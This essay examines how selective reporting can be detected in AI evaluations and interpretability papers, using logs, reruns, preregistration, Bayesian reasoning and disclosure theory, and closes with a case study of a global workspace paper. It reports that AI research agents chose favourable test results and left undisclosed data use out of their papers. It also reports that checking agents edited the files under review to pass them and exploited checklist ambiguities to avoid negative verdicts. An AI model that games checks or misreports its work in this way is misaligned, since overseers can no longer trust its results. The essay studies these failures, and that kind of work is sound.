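Logs record what a procedure produced for the researchers, with the original model and settings, whereas a rerun shows what it tends to produce. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, want logs to include the transcript and the grader's input, rubric and decision, because the grading may be wrong. In one example, a scoring bug had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on a set of software tasks by 16 per cent. Some leaderboards, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release their logs.

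Checking a report doesn't require reading every transcript. If 20 of 400 transcripts are anomalous, a reader who picks 50 at random has about a 6 per cent chance of missing all 20. The sample must be random because keyword searches can miss anomalies, as Dubois and colleagues found with refusals.

Luo and colleagues tested whether AI research systems select favourable results and whether logs help expose this selection. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that design experiments, run them and write a paper. Machine learning researchers develop a method on training and validation data, then measure it on separate test data. Choosing among methods by their test scores makes the chosen method look better than it is.

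For each system, they took 20 research projects and picked five candidate experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so the best candidate on training and validation data now had the worst test score. The component that chooses which experiment to take forward judged each set ten times with each version of the scores, giving 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

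| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

If the systems had ignored the test scores, reversing them would have made no difference. A careful reviewer might distrust an experiment that did well in validation and badly on the test. That could partly explain why the systems chose the first candidate less often, but not why The AI Scientist v2 chose the last candidate about half the time.

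In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in the test data, so that a method without access to those labels should score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three runs. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had peeked at the test data. Instead, the systems had sometimes used part of the data or generated new data, and their papers didn't always mention this.

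To measure the value of logs, they assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half of which had the fault, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect it. With the paper alone, the model was right 51.4 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74.0 per cent and reduced false alarms from 44.3 to 30.0 per cent. For selection of favourable results, detection rose from 32 to 67 per cent of cases, while false alarms changed little, from 25 to 27 per cent.

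That is a clear improvement, but it isn't accurate enough to justify accusing anyone. If 100 of 1,000 papers were selective, the auditor would correctly flag 67 of them at these rates and wrongly flag 243 of the other 900, so only about one flag in five would be right. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the test's faults by hand and adjusted the logs to match, and these faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A newer model might do better.

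Auditors can miss an error even when they have the file that reveals it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a report that gave the rate of confusion between two rare classes as 34 per cent, when the correct figure was 43. Only 5 of 9 AI auditors noticed, because the correct figure was in a notebook's output rather than the main results table.

A reported number can also appear in the logs without supporting the claim made about it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI agents. About four-fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looks for the number accepts 87 to 95 per cent of such errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the context, and human labellers agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. However,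 it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so an unverified claim should not be counted as false.

Even a perfect tracing program would miss some selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another study, *InnovationEval*, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no disclosure. A number chosen this way passes a tracing check, so the auditor has to count the runs to catch the selection.

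Reviewing logs can also clear a report of suspicion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had agents write two research papers, and 7 of 11 people expected them to cherry-pick or p-hack. The researchers reviewed the raw model calls and all the code, and found that the agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. In five cases, a subordinate agent had misreported a result, but the agent in charge caught all five before the final draft.

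These checks assume that the logs are complete. A researcher could delete a failed run, or make it under another account, and the remaining logs would look normal. Gaps in the run numbers may reveal a deletion, and so may a bill for more computing than the logged runs would have used. Even complete logs have limits, since releasing code and results doesn't show whether the experiment could have proved the hypothesis wrong, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out.

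### Checking interpretability papers by running the code

Auditors of an interpretability paper often have the code but no record of the original runs, so they need to rerun the work as well as read it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to build a system of AI agents that does this, described in *The Story is Not the Science*. They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten replications by AI agents, ten open-ended studies by AI agents, and ten published human projects. The system applied a checklist covering whether the work was coherent, reproducible and generalisable. It evaluated each project three times, and a project failed a checklist item if it failed that item in any of the three evaluations. Three of the researchers applied the same checklist by hand, with one of them reviewing each project.

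| Agreement with the human evaluator | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Written report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |
| Code available but not run | not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |

Bai and colleagues report that the restricted versions agreed with people about 45 per cent of the time on average, though agreement depended on what was being judged. The written report was nearly enough for judging whether the research was coherent, including whether the conclusions matched the results, but almost useless for judging whether the results would replicate.

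One of the discrepancies came from an undisclosed exclusion. An AI agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit explained the model. When the checking system followed the stated instructions, it got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention and the human evaluator didn't notice. The omission made the result look worse, so the examples were hardly chosen to improve the fit, but the same line of code could just as easily have made the circuit look better.

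The human evaluators also found an error that the system had missed. A study of how models process several languages reported a score of +0.13 for one neuron as an average over the whole task, but the score came from the translation task alone.

In total, the system found 67 of the 87 failures that people had identified, missing 23 per cent, and reported another 51 that people hadn't. The figures in the paper imply different totals, with about 69 failures found by both and 68 by the system alone. It is unclear how many of the extra failures are real. Researchers rated the system's verdicts above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but those researchers had helped to develop the system. Some of the disagreements were about repetitive code, which doesn't affect whether the results are true. The experiment therefore gives a rough rate of missed failures but no reliable rate of false alarms.

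The checking agents need supervision too. In early runs, they sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting access to the files and tracking every change. They also noticed that Claude Code tended to avoid negative verdicts by using ambiguities in the checklist. A reader who relies on such a system should keep an untouched copy of the code and check the reasons for passes as well as failures.

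### Comparing a report with an earlier plan

Medical researchers must generally register a clinical trial before it starts and list the outcomes they intend to measure, such as survival after one year. Anyone can later compare that list with the published paper, which helps expose the multiple comparisons problem. A useless drug tested on 12 independent outcomes has a 46 per cent chance of appearing to affect at least one of them at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

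In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting. The trial teams had planned 97 primary outcomes, the main ones a trial is designed to measure. Their papers reported 74 correctly and 4 in some other form, and omitted 19. They also reported 451 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes, and added 365 new outcomes without labelling them as new.

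These figures count only undisclosed changes, because Goldacre and colleagues treated an outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared that it had changed. They did not judge whether the undeclared changes made the treatments look better, so the figures do not show how often reporting was selective. They cite an earlier review that found eight studies of that question, in which switching outcomes had favoured significant results in half the trials.

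The comparison depends on the quality of the plan. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial began, so Goldacre and colleagues used shorter registry entries for the rest. One trial had three different lists of outcomes from the same period. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan. The second point is right, but researchers should still declare the change, which is all that Goldacre and colleagues were asking for. Readers should also know when a registry entry is too vague to show what the researchers planned.

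The *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. This took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, even though they were practised at it. They know of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they recorded, both found because they had published their data sheets, and there may be others. The journals published 23 of the team's 58 letters of correction. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received.

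Unlike a rerun or a partial set of logs, a preregistered plan can show which result is missing from a report, though not what that result was. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that a plan for AI research could fix, including the model version, the number of samples and the treatment of refusals. But an AI experiment may take only an afternoon, so researchers could run it in secret before filing a plan. That is harder with a clinical trial, which takes months and involves hospitals and patients. The date on a plan proves only when someone filed it, so a reader would need the logs to check that the first run came later.

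## Deciding what an omission shows about the interpretation

An omission can prove that researchers misdescribed their reporting, but it doesn't by itself refute their interpretation of the model. Even if they left out an output because it seemed to contradict them, it may have been a misleading glitch. Publishing every output wouldn't guarantee that the interpretation is right either. To refute the interpretation, a reader needs the omitted output itself and usually some further checks.

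### Three claims an omission might refute

In the example of the agent that supposedly asks before it deletes files, the researchers print 12 transcripts and describe them as a random sample of 400. Their own notes show that they first excluded every run in which the agent deleted something without asking, so the sample wasn't random, however the agent behaves. Whether the 12 are typical depends on how many runs the researchers excluded. The transcripts still give a fair picture if it was 2 of the 400, but not if it was 200.

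The effect of omitted runs on a stated rate can be calculated. Suppose the researchers report that the agent asked before deleting in 380 of 400 runs, or 95 per cent, but the logs contain another 30 runs that they never mentioned. If the agent deleted without asking in all 30, the rate falls to 88 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is then wrong, and so is a claim that the agent asks at least nine times in ten, but it is still true that the agent usually asks.

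The interpretation goes further beyond the data than the reported rate does, so an omission that changes the rate may not count much against the interpretation. Suppose the researchers explain the agent's caution by saying that it has learned to protect users' files. If they left out thirty runs in which it deleted family photographs without asking, those runs would count heavily against that explanation. They would not if the agent had deleted files because a faulty test environment sent it a false message of approval, even though a scorer that checks only for real approval would lower the rate by just as much.

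### How much support a selective report gives

Bayes' theorem puts numbers on this. Suppose a reader gives the interpretation a probability of 0.6 before she sees the report. She expects the study to turn up an anomaly with probability 0.2 if the interpretation is true and 0.8 if it is false. The report contains no anomaly. Either the study found none, or it found one and the researchers left it out, so what she can learn depends on how often they report their anomalies. If that share is r, whether or not the interpretation is true, then

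P(true | no anomaly reported) = 0.6(1 − 0.2r) / [0.6(1 − 0.2r) + 0.4(1 − 0.8r)].

| Share of anomalies reported | Chance of a clean report if true | Chance of a clean report if false | Probability of the interpretation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

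A clean report raises the probability from 0.6 to about 0.81 if the researchers disclose 90 per cent of their anomalies, but only to about 0.62 if they disclose 10 per cent. Selective reporting thus reduces the support that a clean report gives. It never takes the probability below 0.6 in this example, even if the researchers suppress every anomaly, because the report would then look the same whether or not the interpretation was correct, and so would not be evidence for or against it.

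If the reader finds an anomaly in the logs, the probability that the interpretation is right falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.27. It would have fallen to the same figure if the researchers had reported the anomaly themselves. The drop therefore comes from the anomaly, and its omission adds no further evidence as long as the researchers were equally likely to leave an anomaly out whether or not their interpretation was right.

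If they weren't equally likely, the omission is evidence too. In terms of odds, the calculation has one more factor:

odds after finding an omitted anomaly = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.2 / 0.8) × P(omit | anomaly, true) / P(omit | anomaly, false).

If researchers omit half of their anomalies when the interpretation is true and 90 per cent when it is false, an omission lowers the probability that it is true from 0.27 to about 0.17. Researchers might omit more when it is false if they had already seen other signs that it was failing and become more secretive. But the omission rate could easily be higher when the interpretation is true, because more of the anomalies will then be glitches, and researchers who trace an output to a glitch often delete it without a note. If the two rates were swapped, the omission would raise the probability from 0.27 to about 0.40. A reader needs some evidence about how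 these researchers work before counting the omission against them a second time.

Sometimes a reader knows only that an output is missing, perhaps because the log skips from run 212 to run 214. Suppose run 213 had a 0.2 chance of being anomalous if the interpretation is right and a 0.8 chance if it is wrong, and the researchers drop 90 per cent of anomalous runs and 10 per cent of the rest. The gap alone then lowers the probability that the interpretation is right from 0.6 to about 0.35. If the researchers instead lose anomalous and ordinary runs at the same rate, the probability stays at 0.6.

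### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have studied this kind of inference since the early 1980s, and under some conditions it is very powerful. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that may contain up to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or be vague, but he can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying he had at least three. If he says he has at least six, they should conclude that he has exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Buyers will pay only for the smallest number consistent with his statement, so his best policy is to give the exact number, even when it is low.

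*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, who can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman discloses everything. In a variant where the buyer has time for only k pieces, the salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one shown. Readers can sensibly make the same assumption about a figure showing a feature's twenty strongest examples.

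Applied to AI, the argument would be that a developer who doesn't publish its anomaly count must have a terrible one. Grossman's version requires that buyers know the seller has the information and that the seller can disclose it cheaply in a form others can check. Milgrom's requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom mentions that the number of pieces of data might be unverifiable, but leaves that case to others.

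Later work shows how much depends on that condition. In a model that Dye published in 1985, the sender may have no evidence, and readers can't tell whether it does. Suppose a developer's score on a benchmark is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and readers think there is a 50 per cent chance that it ran the benchmark. Developers that score below about 41 will then say nothing. The silent group also includes developers that never ran the benchmark, who would have averaged 50, so the average for the whole group is about 41. If readers are 90 per cent sure that the developer ran the benchmark, the cut-off falls to 24, and at 99 per cent it falls to 9. Silence is therefore worse news when readers are surer that the developer has a result to report.

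With a large dataset, a sender can gain more by reporting selectively than by staying silent. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Ying Gao, 2022) models senders who drop observations until the rest looks like the complete data from a better case. Suppose a good agent behaves as claimed in 90 per cent of runs and a mediocre one in 50 per cent. A developer with 720 runs of the mediocre agent has 360 good runs and 360 bad ones. If it drops 320 of the bad ones, it has 400 runs with a success rate of 90 per cent, the same as an honest developer with 400 runs of the good agent. Readers who suspect this will discount both reports, so the honest developer with little data is doubted too. According to Gao, senders go back to disclosing everything once readers know how much data they started with. In this example, readers would see that 320 runs were missing.

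Publicly committing to one experiment may not be enough to make a report credible. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to a first experiment, publishes the result, and can then run more in private and show only the favourable ones. If readers know that she could have run at most three more, she can run three uninformative experiments and publish them all, which proves that she is hiding nothing. If they don't know her limit, she can lose credibility whenever she could still gain from a selective follow-up after her first result. Readers usually don't know the limit for AI researchers, because another hundred runs may cost very little and leave no public trace.

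For most AI reports, then, the condition that fails most clearly is that readers know what the researchers hold. Readers can at best verify single printed outputs, not the claim that there were no others. Publishing a count of refusals takes little effort, while clearing a set of transcripts of private data and security flaws may take weeks. Buyers may also be less sceptical than the theory requires. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms may prefer to attract users with cues of trustworthiness rather than with disclosures that users could verify. Even a legal duty doesn't guarantee disclosure. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials that were obliged to submit results, and only about 41 per cent did so within the one-year limit.

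The argument does apply when a reader asks for a specific number that the researchers must have. If their software counts refusals automatically and they won't share the count, their silence is stronger evidence than the original omission. It still justifies only suspicion, because a contract may prevent them from sharing it.

### Blaming the tool, the prompt or the scorer

A defender of the interpretation who is shown the omitted output can say that something else caused it. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, gave the general form of this reply. Scientists derive a prediction from a hypothesis together with assumptions about their instruments and the circumstances. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic doesn't determine which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains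 how W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

Duhem's example was an experiment by Léon Foucault, which many took to refute the theory that light consists of particles, because it showed that light travels faster in air than in water. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Foucault saw a greenish spot to the right of a whitish one. Similarly, an interpretability tool only gives a high number for a recipe for lentil soup. To conclude that the feature doesn't represent deception, one has to assume that the dictionary of features reproduces the network's activations faithfully and that nothing else in the prompt set the feature off. In an evaluation, one has to assume that the scorer recognised a request for permission when the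 agent made one.

Faults like these are one reason the reader in the Bayesian example gave an anomaly a probability of 0.2 even if the interpretation was true. If the tool misfires so often that an anomaly has a probability of 0.6 when the interpretation is true and 0.9 when it is false, the same anomaly lowers the probability of the interpretation only from 0.6 to 0.5. If the original figures are right and a second tool also gives an anomaly, the two anomalies together lower it to about 0.09. This assumes that the tools don't share a fault, so it doesn't apply to running the same tool twice, which would mostly repeat the same mistake.

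Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, objected that Quine's point is much weaker than it sounds, because even if it is psychologically possible to keep any belief, not every way of keeping it is necessarily reasonable. The encyclopedia's reply on Quine's behalf is that people can revise their standards of reasonableness too. That is a serious problem for a general theory of knowledge, but much less of one for someone checking whether a scorer works, because she can test it on fifty transcripts whose correct scores she already knows.

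Blaming an assumption has sometimes been the right response. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and supposed there was an eighth planet. Their calculations of its position led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. The theory also gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. No one found it, and the anomaly remained until Einstein explained it with general relativity.

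Imre Lakatos raised a related difficulty in *Proofs and Refutations*, his study of how mathematicians deal with counterexamples. Under Euler's formula, a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2, but a cube with a cubical hollow inside it gives 4. One response, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to declare that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron. Another, exception-barring, is to restrict the claim to shapes that seem safe, such as convex ones. The narrower claim may be true, so an interpretation can sometimes survive a counterexample by being narrowed. "This feature represents deception, except in recipes" could be correct. But the exception doesn't explain why recipes should be different, and there may be other exceptions that nobody has found. Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that failed for the counterexample, and to add the condition that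 step had assumed to the theorem.

### Telling an exclusion from a rescue

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a way to judge these replies. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) argues that agreement between data and a claim is worthless as evidence if the method would almost certainly have produced it even if the claim were false. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". A claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim.

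In the Bayesian example, a false interpretation produces an anomaly with probability 0.8. If the interpretation is false and the researchers report 90 per cent of anomalies, a reader has a 72 per cent chance of seeing one. If they report only 10 per cent, the chance is 8 per cent, so a report with no anomalies is almost no test of the interpretation. Mayo distinguishes how well a claim has been tested from how probable it is. After such a report, the interpretation still has a probability of 0.62, but nearly all of that comes from the reader's prior opinion.

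Mayo's example of a failed test involves omitted data. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, at Duke University, claimed that their model could predict which chemotherapy would work for a given patient, and over 100 patients signed up for trials that ran from 2007 to 2010. A student had objected that the team kept only the samples that fitted the model best in cross-validation, which is meant to test a model on data not used to build it. The team had removed more than half of the original samples. This meant that the model's success in cross-validation was no evidence that it was right, but it didn't show that the model was wrong. The evidence against the model came from Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, who kept the training and test data separate and found that the predictions were no better than chance. Potti replied that they hadn't used his method.

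A legitimate exclusion leaves the interpretation open to a test it could fail. This suggests a rule that researchers must either state the exclusion before they see the outputs or give a reason for it that leads to a new prediction, which someone then checks.

Suppose the researchers want to drop the recipes, saying that the tool misreads quantities in grams. If they had announced in advance that they would exclude texts with metric quantities, they could do so and report how many they removed. If they thought of it afterwards, they should predict that the feature will stop firing when they rewrite the recipes in cups and spoons, and that it will fire on other harmless texts full of grams, such as dosage tables. If both predictions hold, the fault was in the tool, much as an undiscovered planet, Neptune, accounted for the anomalies in Uranus's orbit. If the feature still fires on the rewritten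 recipes, the explanation fails, as did the proposal that a planet called Vulcan was disturbing Mercury's orbit. In his later work on scientific research programmes, Lakatos similarly asked whether a change to a theory predicted new facts and whether any of them turned out to be true.

Neither alternative is foolproof. Mayo warns that stating a hypothesis in advance doesn't prevent bias, because people still select and interpret the data. A researcher who suspects that recipes won't fit her interpretation could announce beforehand that she will exclude all "non-narrative text". She should therefore give a reason for the exclusion rule that doesn't depend on the interpretation, and apply the rule to outputs that fit as well as to those that don't.

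Rechecking only the flagged runs is a common way to break this last condition without noticing. Suppose the agent deletes without asking in 50 of 100 runs, and the scorer gets 10 per cent of each kind wrong. It misses 5 real anomalies and wrongly flags 5 ordinary runs, so its total is still 50. If the researchers review only the flagged runs, they will rightly clear the 5 false alarms but replace a correct total of 50 with an incorrect 45.

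### Conditions for a real test

To test an interpretation, researchers need to list the outputs it makes unlikely and decide in advance how many of them would lead them to withdraw or narrow it. Otherwise, they can argue over whether each anomaly counts against it. For the cautious agent, they might agree to withdraw "almost always asks" if it deletes without asking in more than 10 of 100 runs.

The test must also have a good chance of exposing a false interpretation. The sample must therefore be large enough that the labeller, despite missing some anomalies, would probably catch one even at the lowest anomaly rate a false interpretation would produce. The sample must come from a known number of outputs, selected by a rule that ignores whether they fit the interpretation, and the person judging the result must see every output in the sample.

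Researchers should check the tool, prompt and scorer separately, on cases where they already know the right answer. For the deception feature, these might be activations that the researchers have altered, so that they know what the readout should show. If the tool fails on these cases, its outputs provide little evidence about the interpretation, whether they are anomalous or fit it.

Critics can select outputs too, so an anomaly that a critic finds in the logs has to meet the same standard. If the agent deletes without asking in one of every 1,000 runs on average, "almost always asks" is true, yet a critic who searches 3,000 runs has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one exception. She should report how many runs she searched. If the exception suggests a new objection, for example that the agent deletes without asking when the disk is nearly full, she should test it on runs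 she hasn't read.

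## A worked case: the global workspace paper

The invented examples so far, the deception feature and the agent that deletes files, each involved one claim. A real interpretability paper makes many claims, and an output missing from one part may have no bearing on the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al.), which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents more than 90 figures in support of a large idea.

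Global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, describes the brain as many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models contain a small set of internal representations that does a similar job, but they take no position on whether models experience anything.

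### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The evidence comes from a new tool, the Jacobian lens. The older logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. The Jacobian lens first corrects for what the remaining layers usually do. In effect, researchers nudge an activation slightly and measure how the final activations change, both at that token and at every later one. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian matrix. Averaging over tokens and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix for each layer:

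J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is t or any later token. The readout is then

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm rescales the result, W_U is the matrix with which the model itself scores every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This produces a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

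In one example, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The list at the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swap the spider component of the activations for an ant component, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 6 instead of 8.

Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its lens vector. The J-space consists of all the activations that are positively weighted sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Without the limit on the number of vectors, the definition would exclude very little, because there are more lens vectors than dimensions. Any activation is the sum of its J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. The J-space component never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

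The formula in the main text measures the effect on the final layer, but according to an appendix, the Sonnet 4.5 lens used throughout the paper measures the effect on the second-to-last layer. This probably matters little, because Gurnee and colleagues compared several such variants and found fairly similar results.

### Results that would count against a workspace

The workspace claim has several parts, each with its own result that would count against it. The results are for Sonnet 4.5 unless the table lists another model.

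| Part of the claim | What would count against it | What Gurnee and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports from the J-space | Swapping the remainder of a concept's representation changes the report just as often | The swapped-in concept reached the top five outputs in 59% of trials with the J-space component and 5% with the remainder |
| Unspoken reasoning goes through it | Swapping the unspoken step leaves the answer unchanged | The answer followed the swap in 70% of trials (54% on Haiku 4.5, 70% on Opus 4.5) |
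| Many processes can use its contents | A swap works for one question about a thing but not for others | 76 of 192 swaps succeeded |
| Routine processing bypasses it | Swaps disturb routine tasks as well | Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed what the model said about a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in Spanish |
| It occupies the middle layers | The lens vectors change evenly from the first layer to the last | The layers form three distinct blocks |

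A single meaningless readout is missing from the middle column because the paper claims only that readouts usually make sense.

The 76 successes out of 192 trials were unevenly distributed. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, so a model asked about France would give China's capital, language and continent. Swaps between number words never worked at normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues print the outcome of all 192 trials, so readers have a complete record of the anomalies.

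The paper notes that swaps mostly failed when the original concept's lens vector was barely active. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for number words miss the directions the model uses. This explanation came after the results, so it needs its own test. The paper also reports a related test on concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "photosynthesis", for which the lens has no vector. It used a variant called the template lens, which builds a vector for a whole word from passages that lead up to it. On 126 questions with an unspoken step of one to four tokens, the ordinary lens did worse as the words got longer, while the template lens's accuracy stayed about the same. This supports the explanation that the lens misses long words, but not that it misses number words, which are already single tokens.

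### One layer map for several models

The most obvious gap concerns the layers. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how similar the lens vectors are to one another, then compare these patterns between layers using centred kernel alignment. Two layers score highly if, for example, "spider" is close to "ant" and far from "Paris" in both. For Sonnet 4.5, the resulting map has an early block that covers about a third of the layers, a long middle block and a small late one. Gurnee and colleagues call these blocks sensory, workspace and motor.

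Beside the map, the global workspace paper notes that in some models the transition is "more gradual, sometimes containing sub-blocks", and that plotting only some of the layers makes the change look sharper than it is. The paper plots 25 evenly spaced layers. If a model had 100 layers, a change spread over four of them could look like a single step.

The global workspace paper doesn't name the other models or say how many were examined. Its appendices include results for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 from other experiments, but no caption there describes a layer map for either model. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel calls the sentence "ominous" and points out that the sharp structure appears only once.

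Gurnee and colleagues tell readers that less tidy maps exist, so this is neither concealment nor selective reporting as defined here. But they give neither an exclusion rule nor a count, so it is not a proper disclosed exclusion either. A one-sentence qualification beside a large figure is not prominent, and many readers will remember only the figure. The researchers probably didn't pick Sonnet 4.5 for its map, since it is the default model for the whole paper.

 

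The omission matters most for the claim that the figure is typical. The paper's title refers to language models in general, but two outside attempts suggest that such a neat map is unusual. Hoel reproduces maps that someone at the AI company Prime Intellect made for a range of open models, apparently with Anthropic's code. He sees no sharp three-part structure in them, but concedes that they are "not an exact replication" and says he doesn't want to rely on them too heavily. His caution is justified because different prompts or a different target layer could change the picture, and a map of every layer would look smoother than Anthropic's even for the same model.

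The other attempt comes from *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher and published alongside an independent replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

Their layer map for Qwen had "somewhat similar squares", but the middle region looked like two or three overlapping bands instead of one block. Block structure may therefore be common, with the sharpness and number of blocks varying by model. Only Anthropic can supply the missing maps for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, because computing them requires access to the models' activations.

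### A boundary drawn after the results

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 and place the workspace between about 38 and 92. Above layer 92, the readout mostly gives the token the model is about to produce. They write in their limitations section that this judgement was "somewhat post-hoc", and that they have no principled definition of the difference between workspace and motor representations.

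Hoel considers this a damaging admission. The lens measures what a model is disposed to say, and that disposition is strongest in the last layers. He argues that the three-part structure exists only because the researchers decided not to count readouts that match the output.

The graphs do cover the late layers, though, and many of the example readouts show the switch to the next token, so no output is missing. The researchers disclosed that they excluded roughly the last 8 per cent of the model's depth, but they stated their rule loosely. They also drew the boundary after looking at the data it describes, so they haven't tested whether there is a separate motor region. They could set a numerical rule using Sonnet 4.5, such as ending the workspace where the lens first predicts the next token half the time, and check whether it gives a similar boundary in Opus 4.5.

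The exact range of layers also varies between experiments. Gurnee and colleagues average over layers 38 to 79 in a test of whether the model repeats its last choice, 38 to 83 in a test of its reaction to words attributed to it that it didn't write, and 38 to 92 in a test of role-play. They state the range each time but don't explain the differences. Repeating all three analyses with one range would show whether the choice of range affects the results.

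At least one important result doesn't depend on where the workspace ends. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied something without naming it. One described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and the model was asked to name either the country or a different one. Deleting the "France" vector at layers 38 to 54, far from the output, hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Deleting another country's vector had a much smaller effect. If the "France" vector were only an early sign of the coming output, deleting it should have made "France" less likely in both cases.

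That experiment covers the 63 items on which the model had originally done both tasks well. The paper gives the exact cut-offs for including an item but not the number of items tried, which is a small reporting gap of its own.

### Readouts that make no sense

Someone who tries the lens on an open model may get strings of unrelated fragments from the early layers. Anthropic didn't hide this problem in its own results. Next to their first interactive example, Gurnee and colleagues warn that readouts in roughly the first third of the model are "noisy and largely uninterpretable". They show statistics for those layers and return to them in the limitations section. They suggest there that either the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens can't read what they contain, but they don't claim to know which is right.

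The paper discloses this exclusion and gives readers reason to expect gibberish from an early layer. The gibberish would be an anomaly only under the stronger claim that the early layers contain no workspace at all, and even then the lens could be the cause.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that odd readouts also occur in the middle layers, and that they have not studied them systematically. Readers therefore can't tell whether the unreadable cases make up 2 per cent of middle-layer readouts or 40 per cent. The appendix prints 50 randomly chosen responses per panel for another experiment, on how models describe experiences. A random sample of middle-layer readouts would be just as useful.

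The global workspace paper discloses several smaller selections in its figures. One figure leaves out fragments that the software couldn't display. Another shows a "curated" part of a larger graph. In a third, two of the nine panels each show the one of five attempts that best reconstructed the activation. Of these selections, only the curation of the graph might depend directly on whether the output fits the workspace claim.

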